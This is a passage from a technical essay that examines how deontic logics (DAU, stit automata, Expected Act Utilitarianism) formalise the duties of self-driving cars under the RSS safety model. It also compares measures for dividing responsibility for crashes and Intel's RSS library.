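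The refraining duty does hold, but it is easy to meet. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point out that a car can meet it with any optimal action that leaves open a future without a collision. The action need not be optimal, though. A car that follows too closely also leaves such a future open, so it meets the duty too, and only driving straight into the car ahead breaks it. A tailgater can even crash without breaking the duty, because it leaves some chance of safety as long as the crash is avoidable. Once the driver ahead has braked, the crash is certain and the car counts as refraining whatever it does.

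Shea-Blymyer and Abbas expect a lower-level controller, which makes decisions more often than the planner, to prevent the collision that the planner has not ruled out. This works if steering or braking can still remove the danger. It does not help the tailgating car, because the gap is already too short.

Under DAU, the ego vehicle has no duty to avoid the crash itself, but it still ought to keep a safe distance, because that is the only optimal action. A car that follows too closely violates this duty even if it does not crash.

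Shea-Blymyer and Abbas judged the avoidance duty differently in their two papers. In 2020, they treated the duty as still in force once a crash had become unavoidable, and saw little value in a duty that no controller could be designed to meet. They preferred the refraining duty because they thought it would logically remove the impossible demand. In 2021, they said the avoidance duty ceases to hold when a crash is inevitable, and counted this as an advantage because the car's objectives then update automatically.

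The 2021 account is right about the logic. The earlier one makes sense if the formula is a design requirement that the car have this duty at every moment. No model in which a crash can become unavoidable meets that requirement. With the avoidance duty, the car might also need an onboard proof engine to work out which duties still hold. The refraining duty never has to be switched off, so it may take less computation. In 2020, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas added that a test engineer should still find out how the car got into such a position, but they regarded this as separate debugging work.

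### From a motorway controller to a weighted automaton

To see which duties an actual design has, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas examined a controller for merging onto a motorway, presented in *Design of a Hybrid Controller for Autonomous Vehicles Driving on Automated Highways* (Girault, 2004). Girault's vehicles do not communicate with each other or with the road. Each has a finite automaton that determines when to enter, merge, yield and exit, and continuous control laws set the acceleration within each state. Girault first established the starting conditions under which a vehicle never hits the one ahead, then extended the result to a whole lane. A third result is that if every vehicle has the controller, no collision can occur during merging, and each vehicle either merges or drops out at the end of the merging lane.

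Shea-Blymyer and Abbas kept the discrete part of this design and turned it into what they call a stit automaton ("stit" is short for "sees to it that"). It has a finite number of states, such as being on the highway or reaching the exit lane, each labeled with the statements that are true in it. The car chooses an action, but the action may lead to any of several states, and the car does not control which. The designer assigns each transition a numerical weight. Following every possible run from the initial state unfolds the automaton into a DAU tree, in which each endless run is a history.

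The value of a history depends on how the designer combines the weights along the run. If each weight is a time to collision, the smallest weight is a natural choice, because it values a run by its closest call. The designer could also use the long-run average or a discounted sum, in which later weights count for less. A plain sum would not work, because with positive weights every endless run would have infinite value and every future would be ideal.

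The automaton includes a collision state, which the car can enter from every normal driving state except doNotEnter, where a vehicle ends up after it has safely abandoned the merge. These transitions are included because another car without the controller may do something reckless.

Three statements about what is possible were checked before any duties, and the automaton satisfies all three: the car can eventually get onto the highway, it can reach the exit lane within four time steps, and it has at least one future without a collision.

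### How the algorithm finds a duty

The algorithm takes an automaton, a state and a statement A, and determines whether the car in that state ought to see to it that A. It works in four steps:

1. For each action available in the state, build a version of the automaton in which the car must begin with that action and is free afterwards.
2. Find the highest and lowest value that a run of each version can have.
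3. Discard an action if its highest value is below the lowest value of some other action. The remaining actions are optimal.
4. For each optimal action, check whether A is true in every run that begins with it. If A fails in even one such run, the car does not have the duty.

The method for the second step depends on how the weights combine. If only the smallest weight counts, the algorithm needs to examine only runs that end up repeating a single loop. If the weights form a discounted sum, value iteration, a standard method for planning problems, finds the best run, and repeating it with the signs of the weights reversed finds the worst. The last step needs only ordinary model checking, which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas do with an existing program called nuXmv. If A has the form "the car deliberately sees to it that B", the algorithm also checks that B was not inevitable.

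The third step is cruder than DAU's definition of dominance, which compares actions column by column. In the table above, keeping a safe distance beats following too closely in every column. But its values range from 1 to 9, and those for following too closely range from 0 to 7. Because these ranges overlap, the algorithm would count following too closely as optimal, and the duty to keep a safe distance would disappear.

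In their 2020 appendix, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas treat the two comparisons as equivalent. They are equivalent only if the table has a single column, which means the automaton represents the other drivers as unpredictability in the ego vehicle's own actions. This simplification causes a problem when every action might end in a crash. If a run is worth its smallest weight and a crash has the lowest weight of all, every action has the same lowest value. No action then dominates another, so careful and reckless driving both count as optimal.

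The algorithm's running time is on the order of 2σ(|T| + c + |T|·2^|φ|), where |T| is the number of states and transitions, σ is the largest number of transitions out of any state, c is the time needed to find the extreme values, and |φ| is the length of the formula to be checked. Doubling the size of the automaton roughly doubles the running time, and adding a single symbol to the formula can do the same. Formulas for duties tend to be short, but automata can grow quickly because a model of several cars is the product of their separate automata. Five cars with ten states each have 100,000 joint states. RSS avoids this growth by considering cars in pairs.

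Conditional duties take more computation, because the algorithm has to follow every possible beginning of a run until it determines whether the condition is true. If each state has three transitions out of it and this takes ten steps, there are 59,049 beginnings to follow.

### The collision results

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first asked whether the car ought to see to it that it never collides. They found that it has this duty only in the state doNotEnter, where the duty holds trivially because the car is no longer taking part in traffic. This result nearly matches the point in RSS that only a parked car is absolutely safe.

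A much weaker duty, to see to it that there is no collision at the next step, failed in the same states. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explain that both duties fail because another car may run into the ego vehicle whatever it does, so none of its actions rules out a crash. Changing the weights can change which actions are optimal, but it cannot help when no action guarantees safety.

The description of the automaton does not quite fit this explanation. In its caption, "collide" is an action that the car can take in every state but one, whereas the explanation requires a crash to be a possible result of every action. The formal definition also allows only one action to lead from a given state to a given next state, so if the automaton has a single collision state, a car with several available actions can enter it directly through only one of them. A separate collision state for each action would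 fix this. Without separate states, whether the car has the next-step duty could depend on the weights after all.

The duty never to collide can also fail to hold for reasons unrelated to other drivers. In DAU, an agent guarantees something only if its *present* action does, and that action leaves the agent's own later choices open. Consider a car alone on a road that ends at a wall. Braking now does not stop it from accelerating into the wall a minute later, so it has no duty never to crash. The duty also does not hold at the start of a modified automaton that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use to study merging, even though a crash there requires the ego vehicle to refuse to yield.

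The most surprising result concerns a conditional duty. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas asked whether, *under the condition that no collision ever happens*, the car ought to see to it that no collision ever happens. This sounds like a tautology, yet it too fails in every state except doNotEnter. (Their algorithm accepts only conditions that are settled within a fixed number of steps, which "no collision ever" is not, but the result follows directly from the definition.)

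The conditional duty fails because the condition affects only half of the definition. The comparison of actions covers only histories in which the condition is true, but the check on what the best actions guarantee covers all their histories. Every action still has a history with a crash, so no action passes the check. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas regard this as a merit because, even assuming that nobody crashes, the ego vehicle has not brought about that outcome alone. If the check also left out the histories in which the condition is false, the duty would hold in every state from which a future without a crash is possible, and it would give no guidance on what the car should do.

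### What remains of a duty after the car has broken it

A car that breaks a duty faces new choices at the next moment, and DAU derives the car's duties afresh from those choices. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that the old duty may not carry over, even if the car can still fulfil it, and they give counterexamples to two plausible principles.

Contrary to one principle, a car that ought to see to it that something is true at the next moment may no longer have that duty when the moment arrives. Suppose the car ought to be in its own lane one second from now, but pulls out instead. A second later it is in the wrong lane, and no action can change where it is at that instant, so the duty has gone, although the car may have a new duty to return.

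The other, more cautious principle is that if the car ought to see to it that something eventually happens, and does not do so now but still could at the next moment, then at the next moment it still ought to. This principle fails in the following example, which has the same structure as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's counterexample. The car is too close to the one ahead and can brake gently or hold its speed. If it holds its speed, a lorry closes up behind it, and the car must then choose again.

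| Choice now | Choice at the next moment | Safe gap restored? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake gently | none needed | yes | 9 |
| Hold speed | Brake hard | yes, but the lorry has to swerve | 2 |
| Hold speed | Hold speed | no | 5 |

At first, braking gently is the only optimal action, so the car has a duty to restore the gap eventually. It holds its speed instead. It could still restore the gap by braking hard, but with the lorry so close, holding its speed now has a value of 5 and braking hard only 2. The car therefore no longer has a duty to restore the gap.

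This seems reasonable, since a driver who braked too late should not cause a second danger to make up for it. But the result comes entirely from the values the designer chose, and DAU itself does not track whether a duty was broken. If the designer had given braking hard a 6, the duty would have survived.

The car acts against its duty in both counterexamples, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas looked for patterns that hold when it acts optimally. They found that the first principle is then valid, and that the second is valid in a slightly different form. In that form, if the car ought to see to it that something eventually happens, the thing cannot happen now, and the car acts optimally, then the duty continues at the next moment. They also proved that if the car ought to do one thing now or another next, and it acts optimally while ruling out the first, then it ought to do the second at the next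 moment.

However, the duties that persist in this way are empty. Once the car takes an optimal action that guarantees the gap will be restored, the gap is restored in every history that remains open, so the car fulfils the duty at the next moment whatever it does. Engineers therefore learn little from these patterns about the case that matters most to them, in which the car has done something wrong.

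Shea-Blymyer and Abbas have one result for that case, also about duties with two alternatives. It holds only in models where all the car's best actions guarantee the second alternative whenever the car has ruled out the first but can still guarantee the second. This condition is nearly the same as the conclusion, but a designer can use it to see what to look for in the values.

Other logicians have tried to build persistence into the logic itself. In *What I Fail to Do Today, I Have to Do Tomorrow*, Broersen and Brunel (2008) combine a logic of time with a logic of obligation so that duties about the future last until somebody fulfils them. In related work, they count a history as ideal only if it has the same past as the actual one. Duties then carry over from any state in which no duty about the present moment is violated. After a violation, a lower standard of what is ideal applies, so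 in this approach too a violation can interrupt a duty.

RSS has no such gap for a car that is following too closely. It requires the proper response for as long as the distance is unsafe, even if the car failed to brake earlier. In DAU, the tailgater's fault lies in an earlier choice, so an investigator who examined only the moment before the crash would find that the car had not violated any version of rule 1.

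### The rule, the logic or the model

Much of the problem comes from the wording of rule 1, because the short version leaves out the RSS assumption that the car ahead neither reverses nor brakes harder than B. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found the short version inadequate. They describe two cars driving slowly up a hill, where the front car slows and then rolls backwards into the rear car. The rear car has technically hit the front car from behind, but by common sense the front car is responsible.

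One repair is to put the assumption into the duty. Let r mean "the car ahead stays within the assumed limits". The ego vehicle then ought to see to it that, if r is true, it does not hit the car ahead:

⊙[α cstit: r ⇒ ¬φ]

In the table of following distances, r is true when the car ahead drives on or brakes normally. Keeping a safe distance prevents a crash in either case, so the careful car has this duty and fulfils it, while the tailgater breaks it. DAU's conditional ought would not give this result, because its final check includes the history in which the car ahead stops dead.

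The repaired duty still lapses when the gap is too short for the ego vehicle to avoid a crash even if the car ahead brakes normally, for instance after another car has cut in. The ego vehicle then needs a second duty, to brake until the gap is safe again. It can fulfil this duty whatever the driver ahead does, as long as its tyres grip. RSS already includes such a duty in its proper response.

The automaton represents only one kind of collision, so it cannot distinguish a car that runs into the one ahead from a car that another vehicle hits. The model checker therefore tested a duty never to be in any collision, which is far more than rule 1 requires and more than RSS guarantees.

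Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe avoiding collisions as a "group task". Girault's theorem supports this description, since all the vehicles together can guarantee that nobody crashes, although no single vehicle can. A group duty gives the individual driver no guidance at a junction without signs, but it gives some here, because each vehicle can follow the controller without knowing what the others will do, and if they all follow it, the group fulfils its duty. But when one reckless driver causes a crash, the whole group has failed, and the group duty does not distinguish that driver from the careful ones.

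Another reply is to demand a low probability of a crash instead of a guarantee against one. *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2022) introduced a logic for this purpose, Expected Act Utilitarianism. In this logic, an action is optimal if no other action has a higher expected value, and a duty may contain a probability, as in "the car ought to see to it that the chance of a crash is at most one in a thousand".

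Suppose the car ahead has a 90% chance of driving on, a 9.9% chance of braking normally and a 0.1% chance of stopping dead. Keeping a safe distance then has an expected value of about 8.9, following too closely 6.3, and driving into the car ahead 0. Keeping a safe distance is the only optimal action, and it has a 0.1% chance of ending in a crash. The car therefore has the duty just described, and the mere possibility that another driver will cause a crash no longer cancels it.

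The new logic can also account for the car's own later choices. It does this with strategies, which fix an action for each future moment (Makarova and Abbas, 2025, *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*). A car alone on the road to the wall can guarantee that it will not crash by adopting a strategy of braking in time.

The threshold creates a new problem, because making it stricter can remove the duty to avoid a crash. If the designer sets it at one in ten thousand, the car in the example no longer has the duty, because its best action, which is the same as before, carries ten times that risk. The car can also lose the duty on ice, where even the safest available action may exceed the threshold.

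Makarova and Abbas concede that such thresholds can look arbitrary, but reply that engineers often derive them from component failure rates and a wider argument about acceptable risk. This is a good answer for brakes and sensors, which a manufacturer can test, but a weaker one for other drivers, whose behaviour varies from place to place and may change in response to the car. Makarova and Abbas treat other agents as part of the environment's uncertainty, so a reckless driver and a patch of ice enter the calculation in the same way. In a city where one driver in fifty stops dead without warning, a car that keeps the same distance has a 2% chance of a crash. Unless it can lower that risk, perhaps by leaving a larger gap, it loses a duty it would have among calmer drivers.

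## Permission to help cause a crash between two other cars

RSS determines the ego vehicle's duties towards every other car separately. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas object that this allows a car to help cause a crash between two others. In one example, the ego vehicle brakes repeatedly, the car behind has to brake too, and a third car runs into the back of it. In the other, the ego vehicle suddenly cuts across two lanes, and a driver it speeds past overreacts and hits another car. The ego vehicle hits nobody in either example, but most people would say it was partly at fault.

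They support the objection with a derivation in DAU. RSS does have the gap they point to, but the derivation does not fit their examples, and the RSS passages they cite do not permit a car to help cause a crash between two others.

### Refraining from refraining

Let φ mean "two other cars collide". Shea-Blymyer and Abbas assume that the ego vehicle, α, can facilitate this collision, and they write facilitating it as [α dstit: φ], which means that α deliberately sees to it that φ. The ego vehicle refrains from facilitating the collision if it deliberately sees to it that it does not facilitate it. It can also refrain from refraining. On their reading, RSS permits this because crashes between other cars are not the ego vehicle's concern. But in this logic, refraining from refraining is equivalent to doing, so RSS would permit the ego vehicle to see to a crash between two other cars.

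A small tree is enough to prove the equivalence. Suppose the ego vehicle can swerve or stay in its lane. If it swerves, two other cars collide in every history still possible. If it stays in its lane, at least one history has no collision.

*Session 9*, a set of course notes from Ruhr University Bochum, gives an alternative definition that makes the proof easier. An agent deliberately sees to it that A when the agent's action guarantees A and another available action would not have guaranteed it. The second condition is equivalent to requiring that A was not bound to be true anyway, because A is bound to be true exactly when every available action guarantees it. One can then fill in the table row by row.

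| | Ego vehicle swerves | Ego vehicle stays in its lane |
|---|---|---|
| It sees to the crash: [α dstit: φ] | true | false |
| It refrains: [α dstit: ¬[α dstit: φ]] | false | true |
| It refrains from refraining: [α dstit: ¬[α dstit: ¬[α dstit: φ]]] | true | false |

Only swerving guarantees the crash, so the car sees to the crash only if it swerves. Only staying then guarantees that the car does not see to the crash, so the car refrains only if it stays. By the same reasoning, it refrains from refraining only if it swerves. The top and bottom rows therefore match, as the equivalence requires. They also match if neither action guarantees the crash or both do, because all three statements are then false for both actions. With more than two actions, the same proof applies to all the actions that guarantee the crash.

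*The deliberative stit* (Belnap and Horty, 1995) sets out the operator and its treatment of omissions. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas take the equivalence, which logicians have nicknamed "refref", from Horty's later book, and *Doing and refraining from refraining* is devoted to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an older account by von Wright, in which an agent refrains from doing something if it can do it and does not. The two accounts agree in Horty's logic, so a car that could not have guaranteed the crash does not refrain from it.

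### Braking does not guarantee the crash

In their own examples, the ego vehicle cannot guarantee the crash. Suppose three cars are travelling at 30 m/s. The ego vehicle is in front, the middle car follows at the safe distance of 83 m, and the last car is only 20 m behind the middle one. The ego vehicle brakes to a stop at 6 m/s² for no reason. If the middle driver brakes just as hard, and the last driver reacts after one second and then brakes at the same rate, the last car needs 30 m more than the middle car to stop. It has only 20 m, so it hits the middle car at a relative speed of 6 m/s.

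But the middle driver has enough room to brake at 4 m/s², which is all that RSS requires with the values used here, and the last car would then stop in time. So there is still a possible history without a crash if the ego vehicle brakes, and [α dstit: φ] is false whether it brakes or not. By the definitions above, the ego vehicle neither facilitates the crash, nor refrains, nor refrains from refraining, so the equivalence is still valid but has nothing to apply to here.

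RSS would still have this problem if it included a duty to see to it that one does not deliberately see to a crash between others. The ego vehicle would fulfil this duty while braking, just as a tailgater fulfils the refraining version of rule 1.

The argument works better if φ contains a probability, such as "the chance that the other two cars collide is at least one in a hundred". The ego vehicle can guarantee this by braking, even though it cannot guarantee the crash itself, and the equivalence still applies because it holds for any φ. Expected Act Utilitarianism can express statements about probability, but someone would again have to choose the threshold, and in dense traffic almost any braking increases the risk for someone further back.

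### What Remarks 1 and 8 say

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas support their reading of RSS with two remarks by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, both headed "No contradictions and star-shape calculations". In these remarks, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain why a car's duties towards its various neighbours never conflict. Remark 1 covers the case of a single lane.

Remark 8 extends it to places where routes meet or divide. Under the simpler definitions, a car at a fork could have a duty towards one neighbour to go straight on and a duty towards another to follow the bend. The revised definitions avoid this conflict by making each proper response a form of braking, lengthwise or sideways relative to the car's own route, because a car can do both at once. If the car cannot tell which route another car will take, it has to satisfy the proper response for every possible route.

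Neither remark mentions a crash between two other cars. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas infer the permission from the absence of a duty. This is legitimate in DAU, where an agent may do whatever it has no duty to prevent. But in this sense RSS also permits conduct it doesn't address, such as sounding the horn all night.

The stated aims of RSS conflict with this permission. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a car that will "never be part of the *cause* of an accident", which demands more than never being to blame for its own collisions. The fifth rule also makes an exception where avoiding one crash would cause another.

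The detailed duties fall short of these aims. An evasive swerve that respects the ego vehicle's duties to each road user is legal even if it startles a driver into hitting a third car. The same applies to the change across two lanes. Passing the other driver too closely breaks a duty to that driver, so that case needs no rule about third parties. But if the ego vehicle keeps its distance, it breaks no duty, whatever the other driver then does.

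In the braking example, the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s², which is below the RSS limit of 8 m/s². The last driver, who was following too closely, is responsible for the crash. That seems right but incomplete, because RSS has no rule against braking for no reason and so assigns the ego vehicle no responsibility for its part in the crash. This part of the objection is sound, and it does not depend on the logic of refraining.

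### Why RSS leaves third parties out

RSS provides some protection against crashes between other cars, because its rules also give those cars duties towards each other. If the last driver had kept a safe distance, the ego vehicle's pointless braking would have been harmless. Under the model's assumptions, a car that follows the rules can contribute to a crash between two others only if at least one of them breaks a rule.

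Extra duties concerning third parties would threaten the main advantages of the pairwise design. With ten neighbours, the ego vehicle would have to predict how its own action might change what the two drivers in each of 45 pairs do to each other. This requires a model of how drivers react, and the proof that nobody crashes would be only as reliable as that model. The present proof depends only on limits on acceleration, braking and response times.

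A duty to protect other cars from crashing into each other could also conflict with the ego vehicle's duty to avoid its own crashes. If a child runs into the road, the ego vehicle has to brake, but a duty to protect the two cars behind it might forbid braking. RSS would need to specify which duty takes priority. According to Remark 1, a similar contradiction could arise if cars also had to speed up for fast traffic behind them.

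These are good reasons for keeping third parties out of the strict duties, but weaker ones for ignoring them entirely, because many human drivers follow too closely and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want the car to make up for reasonable mistakes by others.

### Measuring lost options

Several researchers have proposed measures of how much each road user contributes to what happens, and most of them do not require that anyone's action guarantee a crash. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, start from the idea that one road user influences another by taking away safe options. They compare what a road user did with an expected move, such as carrying on at the same speed and in the same direction. The influence of road user i on road user j is then

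(V_expected − V_actual) / V_expected

V_actual measures the range of accelerations that j could choose without a collision, given what everyone else is doing. V_expected measures the same range if i had made the expected move instead. The result is limited to values between −1 and 1.

In the paper's introductory example, a robot making a U-turn cuts across a pedestrian's path. The pedestrian has 30% fewer safe options than if the robot had gone straight, so the robot's influence on the pedestrian is 0.3. The pedestrian slows down, which gives the robot about 10% more options, so the pedestrian's influence on the robot is −0.1.

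Another of their examples resembles the objection to RSS. One road user approaches a second from behind, while a third cuts across in front of the second. The road user behind has an influence of 0.2 on the middle one, and the road user in front has an influence of 0.1. These values stay the same whether the middle one slows and collides with the one behind, gets through safely, or speeds up and hits the one in front. In the last case, the road user behind is not involved in the crash but still has a measured influence on the movement that led to it.

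The measure also gives unexpected results for braking. In one case where two paths cross, a road user that slows down restricts the other (a value of 0.1), while one that speeds up gives the other more room (−0.2) because it clears the crossing sooner.

George and colleagues' measure of influence would detect only part of the effect in the chain of braking cars. It changes one road user's action and keeps everyone else's fixed, but the ego vehicle affects the last car only through the middle driver's reaction. The measure would therefore show the ego vehicle influencing the middle car but not the last. George and colleagues also acknowledge that the measure ignores how the road users got into their positions and treats them as points that can accelerate in any direction, which suits pedestrians better than cars.

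The individual measure also fails when two road users independently take away the same options. If two accelerate towards a third standing between them, the third has no safe option left, but each of the two has an influence of zero because the other alone would have been enough. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the actions of a whole group at once. In a simulated crossing with one robot and seven pedestrians, the robot restricted three pedestrians by the individual measure and all seven by the group measure, sometimes jointly with a pedestrian. In further simulations of three kinds of crossing with eight road users, 250 cases of each, group effects were strongest when everybody crossed aggressively, and they weakened with distance. The simulated road users moved on a grid and did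 not react to each other, so this version does not capture a chain of reactions either.

### Dividing responsibility for a crash

Another approach is to start from a crash that has happened and work out who could have prevented it. *Who is Responsible?* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a measure called the degree of responsibility. For each moment before the crash, the researchers imagine that some of the vehicles had taken the safest available action while the rest did what they really did. From the next moment on, all vehicles act as safely as possible. The researchers calculate the probability of a crash in each case and add up the results over time. They divide responsibility using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. It adds the vehicles to the safe group one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each vehicle reduces the risk when it joins.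 They then scale the shares to add up to 1.

In one case from Niu and colleagues, a car making a U-turn collides with a motorcycle while another car drives in the motorcycle's lane. Either the turning car or the motorcycle could have prevented the crash by stopping. Whichever joins the safe group first removes the risk, and each comes before the other in half of the possible joining orders, so each has a share of 0.5. The other car has a share of 0. The calculation does not depend on who was turning and who was going straight, and they acknowledge that they leave out traffic law and convention.

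They tested the measure on three crash scenarios in a driving simulator. Apart from the U-turn, these were a car hitting a stationary pedestrian and a car merging into a truck on a highway, and in both the whole share went to that car. The calculation took 3.0 and 1.6 seconds for these two-vehicle scenarios, and 88 seconds for the U-turn, which had three vehicles.

Niu and colleagues say that their measure does not yet cover a chain of collisions after a leading vehicle brakes abruptly, a case very close to the first example against RSS. This gap seems to come from the definition, which assumes that everyone acts as safely as possible after the moment in question. Braking therefore adds nothing to the measured risk if the others still have time to avoid a crash.

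*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) presents a measure that does better on this point. It also uses the Shapley value, but it fixes the strategies that some agents actually followed and lets all the others do their best to prevent the outcome. Mu and Najib contrast this with "sees to it that" logics, which describe what an agent can guarantee.

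Their example has two cars approaching a snowy junction. If the first car brakes, it fails to stop with probability 0.2, and the second fails with probability 0.6. In fact neither brakes, and they crash. If only the first car's choice is fixed, the second brakes and the probability of a crash is 0.6. If only the second car's choice is fixed, it is 0.2. If both brake, it is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The shares are therefore:

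- first car: ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- second car: ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The first car bears more responsibility because it had the better chance of stopping. The two shares add up to 0.88 because a risk of 0.12 would have remained even if both cars had braked.

The same definition applies to the three cars in a line. The crash required the ego vehicle to brake, the middle driver to brake hard and the last driver to follow too closely. If the model treats all three as choices, any one of them could have prevented the crash, so each has a share of one third. This fits the intuition that the ego vehicle contributed to the crash, although its braking did not guarantee it.

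But the ego vehicle would have the same share if it had braked for a child, because the calculation considers only the crash between the other two cars. The share measures how much a driver contributed, not whether the driver did anything wrong. Mu and Najib say they are not formalising moral responsibility. They give mathematical results on how fairly the measure divides responsibility and how hard it is to compute, but do not test it on traffic data.

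### Using the measures in a car

Two other papers from 2026 apply ideas of this kind to learned driving systems. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* trains a neural network to estimate how responsibility is divided among any number of road users. The network's predictions matched the researchers' intuitions in a real driving scene, but most of the recorded traffic moved at constant speed and gave the network few different patterns of responsibility to learn from.

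*CARGO* (2026) uses estimates of causal responsibility to train cars to merge cooperatively. In medium traffic, the full system succeeded in 50.7% of attempts and crashed in 2.7%. When the researchers replaced its estimate of which cars affect which others with the assumption that every car affects every other, success fell to 23% and crashes rose to 16%. Estimating which cars affect which others evidently helped, but the comparison does not test whether the responsibility shares were right.

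George and colleagues propose using the RSS proper response as the expected move in their measure. This alone would not solve the braking problem. RSS usually allows a range of actions, so someone would still have to choose one as the expected move. If they chose braking, the ego vehicle's influence would be zero by definition.

A car could also use the measure to plan. It would compare many possible accelerations, rule out those that lead to a collision, and choose the one that restricts other road users least. The choice depends heavily on whether the car minimizes the average restriction across road users or the restriction on the one worst affected.

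This kind of planning could be combined with RSS if the car chose only among actions that RSS allows. The theorem would still hold, because every choice would comply with the rules, and the measure could never override a duty under RSS, such as braking when a child runs into the road. In the braking example, RSS allows the ego vehicle either to brake or to drive on, and driving on would score better on the measure because braking takes options away from the middle car. The main obstacle is computing time. George and colleagues consider their measure too slow for use on the road and suggest training a faster system to imitate it.

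## A car about to be hit from behind

In the chain of braking cars, the ego vehicle was unharmed while two cars collided behind it. If the driver directly behind fails to brake in time, that driver hits the ego vehicle instead. RSS makes the rear driver responsible for preventing this collision. Its basic rules never require the front car to speed up or move aside, even if the road ahead is empty, but they forbid it to brake harder than the limit B while the gap behind it is unsafe.

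Intel's *ad-rss-lib Realization* documents an open-source RSS library that implements the basic rule in the simplest way. If the ego vehicle is in front and the gap is unsafe, the other vehicle has to brake, and the library issues no lengthwise response for the ego vehicle. The examples below use the starting values in Intel's *Parameter Discussion*: a response time of 1 s for the ego vehicle and 2 s for everyone else, a maximum acceleration of 3.5 m/s², and braking rates of 4 m/s² for b and 8 m/s² for B.

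### The braking limit and a child in the road

Suppose a child runs out in front of the ego vehicle while another car is too close behind. Usually the braking limit does no harm. At 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), the ego vehicle's safe distance to a person standing in the road is about 54 m. If the child appears further away than that, the ego vehicle can stop by braking at 4 m/s², well within the limit.

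The conflict arises when the child appears much closer. Intel notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s². At that rate, a car whose brakes take hold 10 m before the child stops after 8.2 m. A car that keeps to the 8 m/s² limit needs 12.3 m, so it hits the child at 6 m/s. On a road where cars have priority, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not hold the car responsible for hitting a pedestrian who steps out inside the safe distance. RSS would therefore forbid the braking that saves the child and would not blame the car for the collision.

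This is hard to reconcile with Mobileye's plain-language account of rule 5, which puts avoiding a crash above all the car's other aims, as long as the car hits nobody else. The formal version keeps the limit, because it also restricts evasive manoeuvres to braking of at most B.

The braking limit is meant to protect the car behind, but it gives that car little protection here. Suppose the rear car is also travelling at 14 m/s and is exactly at its safe distance of 78 m. If the ego vehicle brakes at 12 m/s² instead of 8, its stopping distance is 4.1 m shorter. In the worst case, the rear car then hits it at 5.7 m/s, but only if the rear driver first accelerates to 21 m/s and then brakes at no more than 4 m/s². The limit does not help a tailgater, since a driver 15 m behind who takes the full 2 s to respond hits the stationary ego vehicle at 14 m/s under either braking rate.

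A revised rule could let the car brake harder than the limit when doing so would keep it from hitting a person. If the exception applies only after somebody has broken the rules, as the child has here, the theorem that nobody crashes when everybody follows RSS still holds. Intel doubts more generally whether it is "possible and tolerable" to restrict braking below what a car can physically do, and its library places no such limit on the front car.

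### Why the front car need not speed up

In Remark 1, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a slightly different proper response, in which the front car also has to accelerate a little when another car approaches fast from behind. This obligation might seem obvious when, for example, a truck is about to hit the car.

Requiring the ego vehicle to speed up for the car behind would create a conflict when the car ahead is braking too. The ego vehicle's duty towards the car ahead limits its acceleration to at most −4 m/s². Its existing duty towards the car behind requires at least −8 m/s², so any value between the two satisfies both. If the duty towards the car behind instead required at least 1 m/s², the ego vehicle could not satisfy both.

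The pairwise calculation would then no longer work. Remark 1 is therefore an argument against an unconditional duty to accelerate. Rule 5 adds a duty that applies only when it is compatible with the other duties, which would avoid the contradiction.

### When rule 5 requires the car to move

The formal version of rule 5 starts with a *naive prediction* that the other vehicle will keep its present acceleration. Under this prediction, a braking vehicle slows to a standstill and stays there, and a truck travelling at a steady 20 m/s continues at that speed forever.

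An *evasive manoeuvre* is a plan for the ego vehicle's movements over a set planning time. If the other vehicle behaves as predicted, the two must not collide during that time and must be out of the dangerous situation by the end of it. The manoeuvre is *legal* if its accelerations stay within the model's limits throughout and, at the first instant, also respect the ego vehicle's basic proper response to every other road user.

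The duty applies if the situation is dangerous, the other vehicle has not responded properly, and a legal evasive manoeuvre exists. The ego vehicle must then carry one out while still obeying the basic rules. Because the basic rules always come first, the proof that nobody crashes still holds.

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 20 m/s on an empty road and a truck approaches from behind at 25 m/s. The truck's safe distance is 160 m, and once it is closer than that, its driver has 2 s to respond. If the driver does not brake in that time, the truck closes to 150 m. The ego vehicle can restore a safe gap by accelerating at 3.5 m/s² for about 1.4 s, to 25 m/s. It now has to do this or carry out another legal manoeuvre, such as changing lanes. If the ego vehicle is also too close to a car ahead, and its time to respond to that car has passed, any legal manoeuvre must begin with braking of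 at least 4 m/s². Accelerating away is then illegal, so rule 5 does not require it.

Rule 5 supplies the missing duty, but it also has an odd consequence because the definition does not require a crash to be imminent. A driver who persistently follows too closely also fails to respond properly, and can therefore oblige the car in front to get away. If both cars are travelling at 25 m/s and the tailgater is 20 m behind, the ego vehicle could restore a safe gap in its own lane by accelerating to about 43 m/s (155 km/h) in just over 5 s, or by driving at 30 m/s for about 22 s. Whether the slower option counts depends on the planning time, which the definition does not specify. The tailgater may also speed up, in which case the duty would start again.

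The limit on sideways acceleration matters just as much. Intel suggests that the model allow a legal manoeuvre no more than 0.2 m/s², at which a car needs about 4.5 s to move 2 m sideways. Intel chose this low value so that cars in neighbouring lanes could pass each other without triggering a response, but it rules out most swerves in an emergency.

Intel's library does not implement rule 5. According to its documentation, the library does not predict what other vehicles will do and has no information about where the road is free, so it cannot determine whether an evasive manoeuvre would work. The planner may still find a better escape, such as braking harder or changing lanes faster, provided that this creates no other conflict and respects the restrictions the library has issued. A car in front of a speeding truck is therefore allowed, but not required, to escape.

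### Between a braking car and a truck

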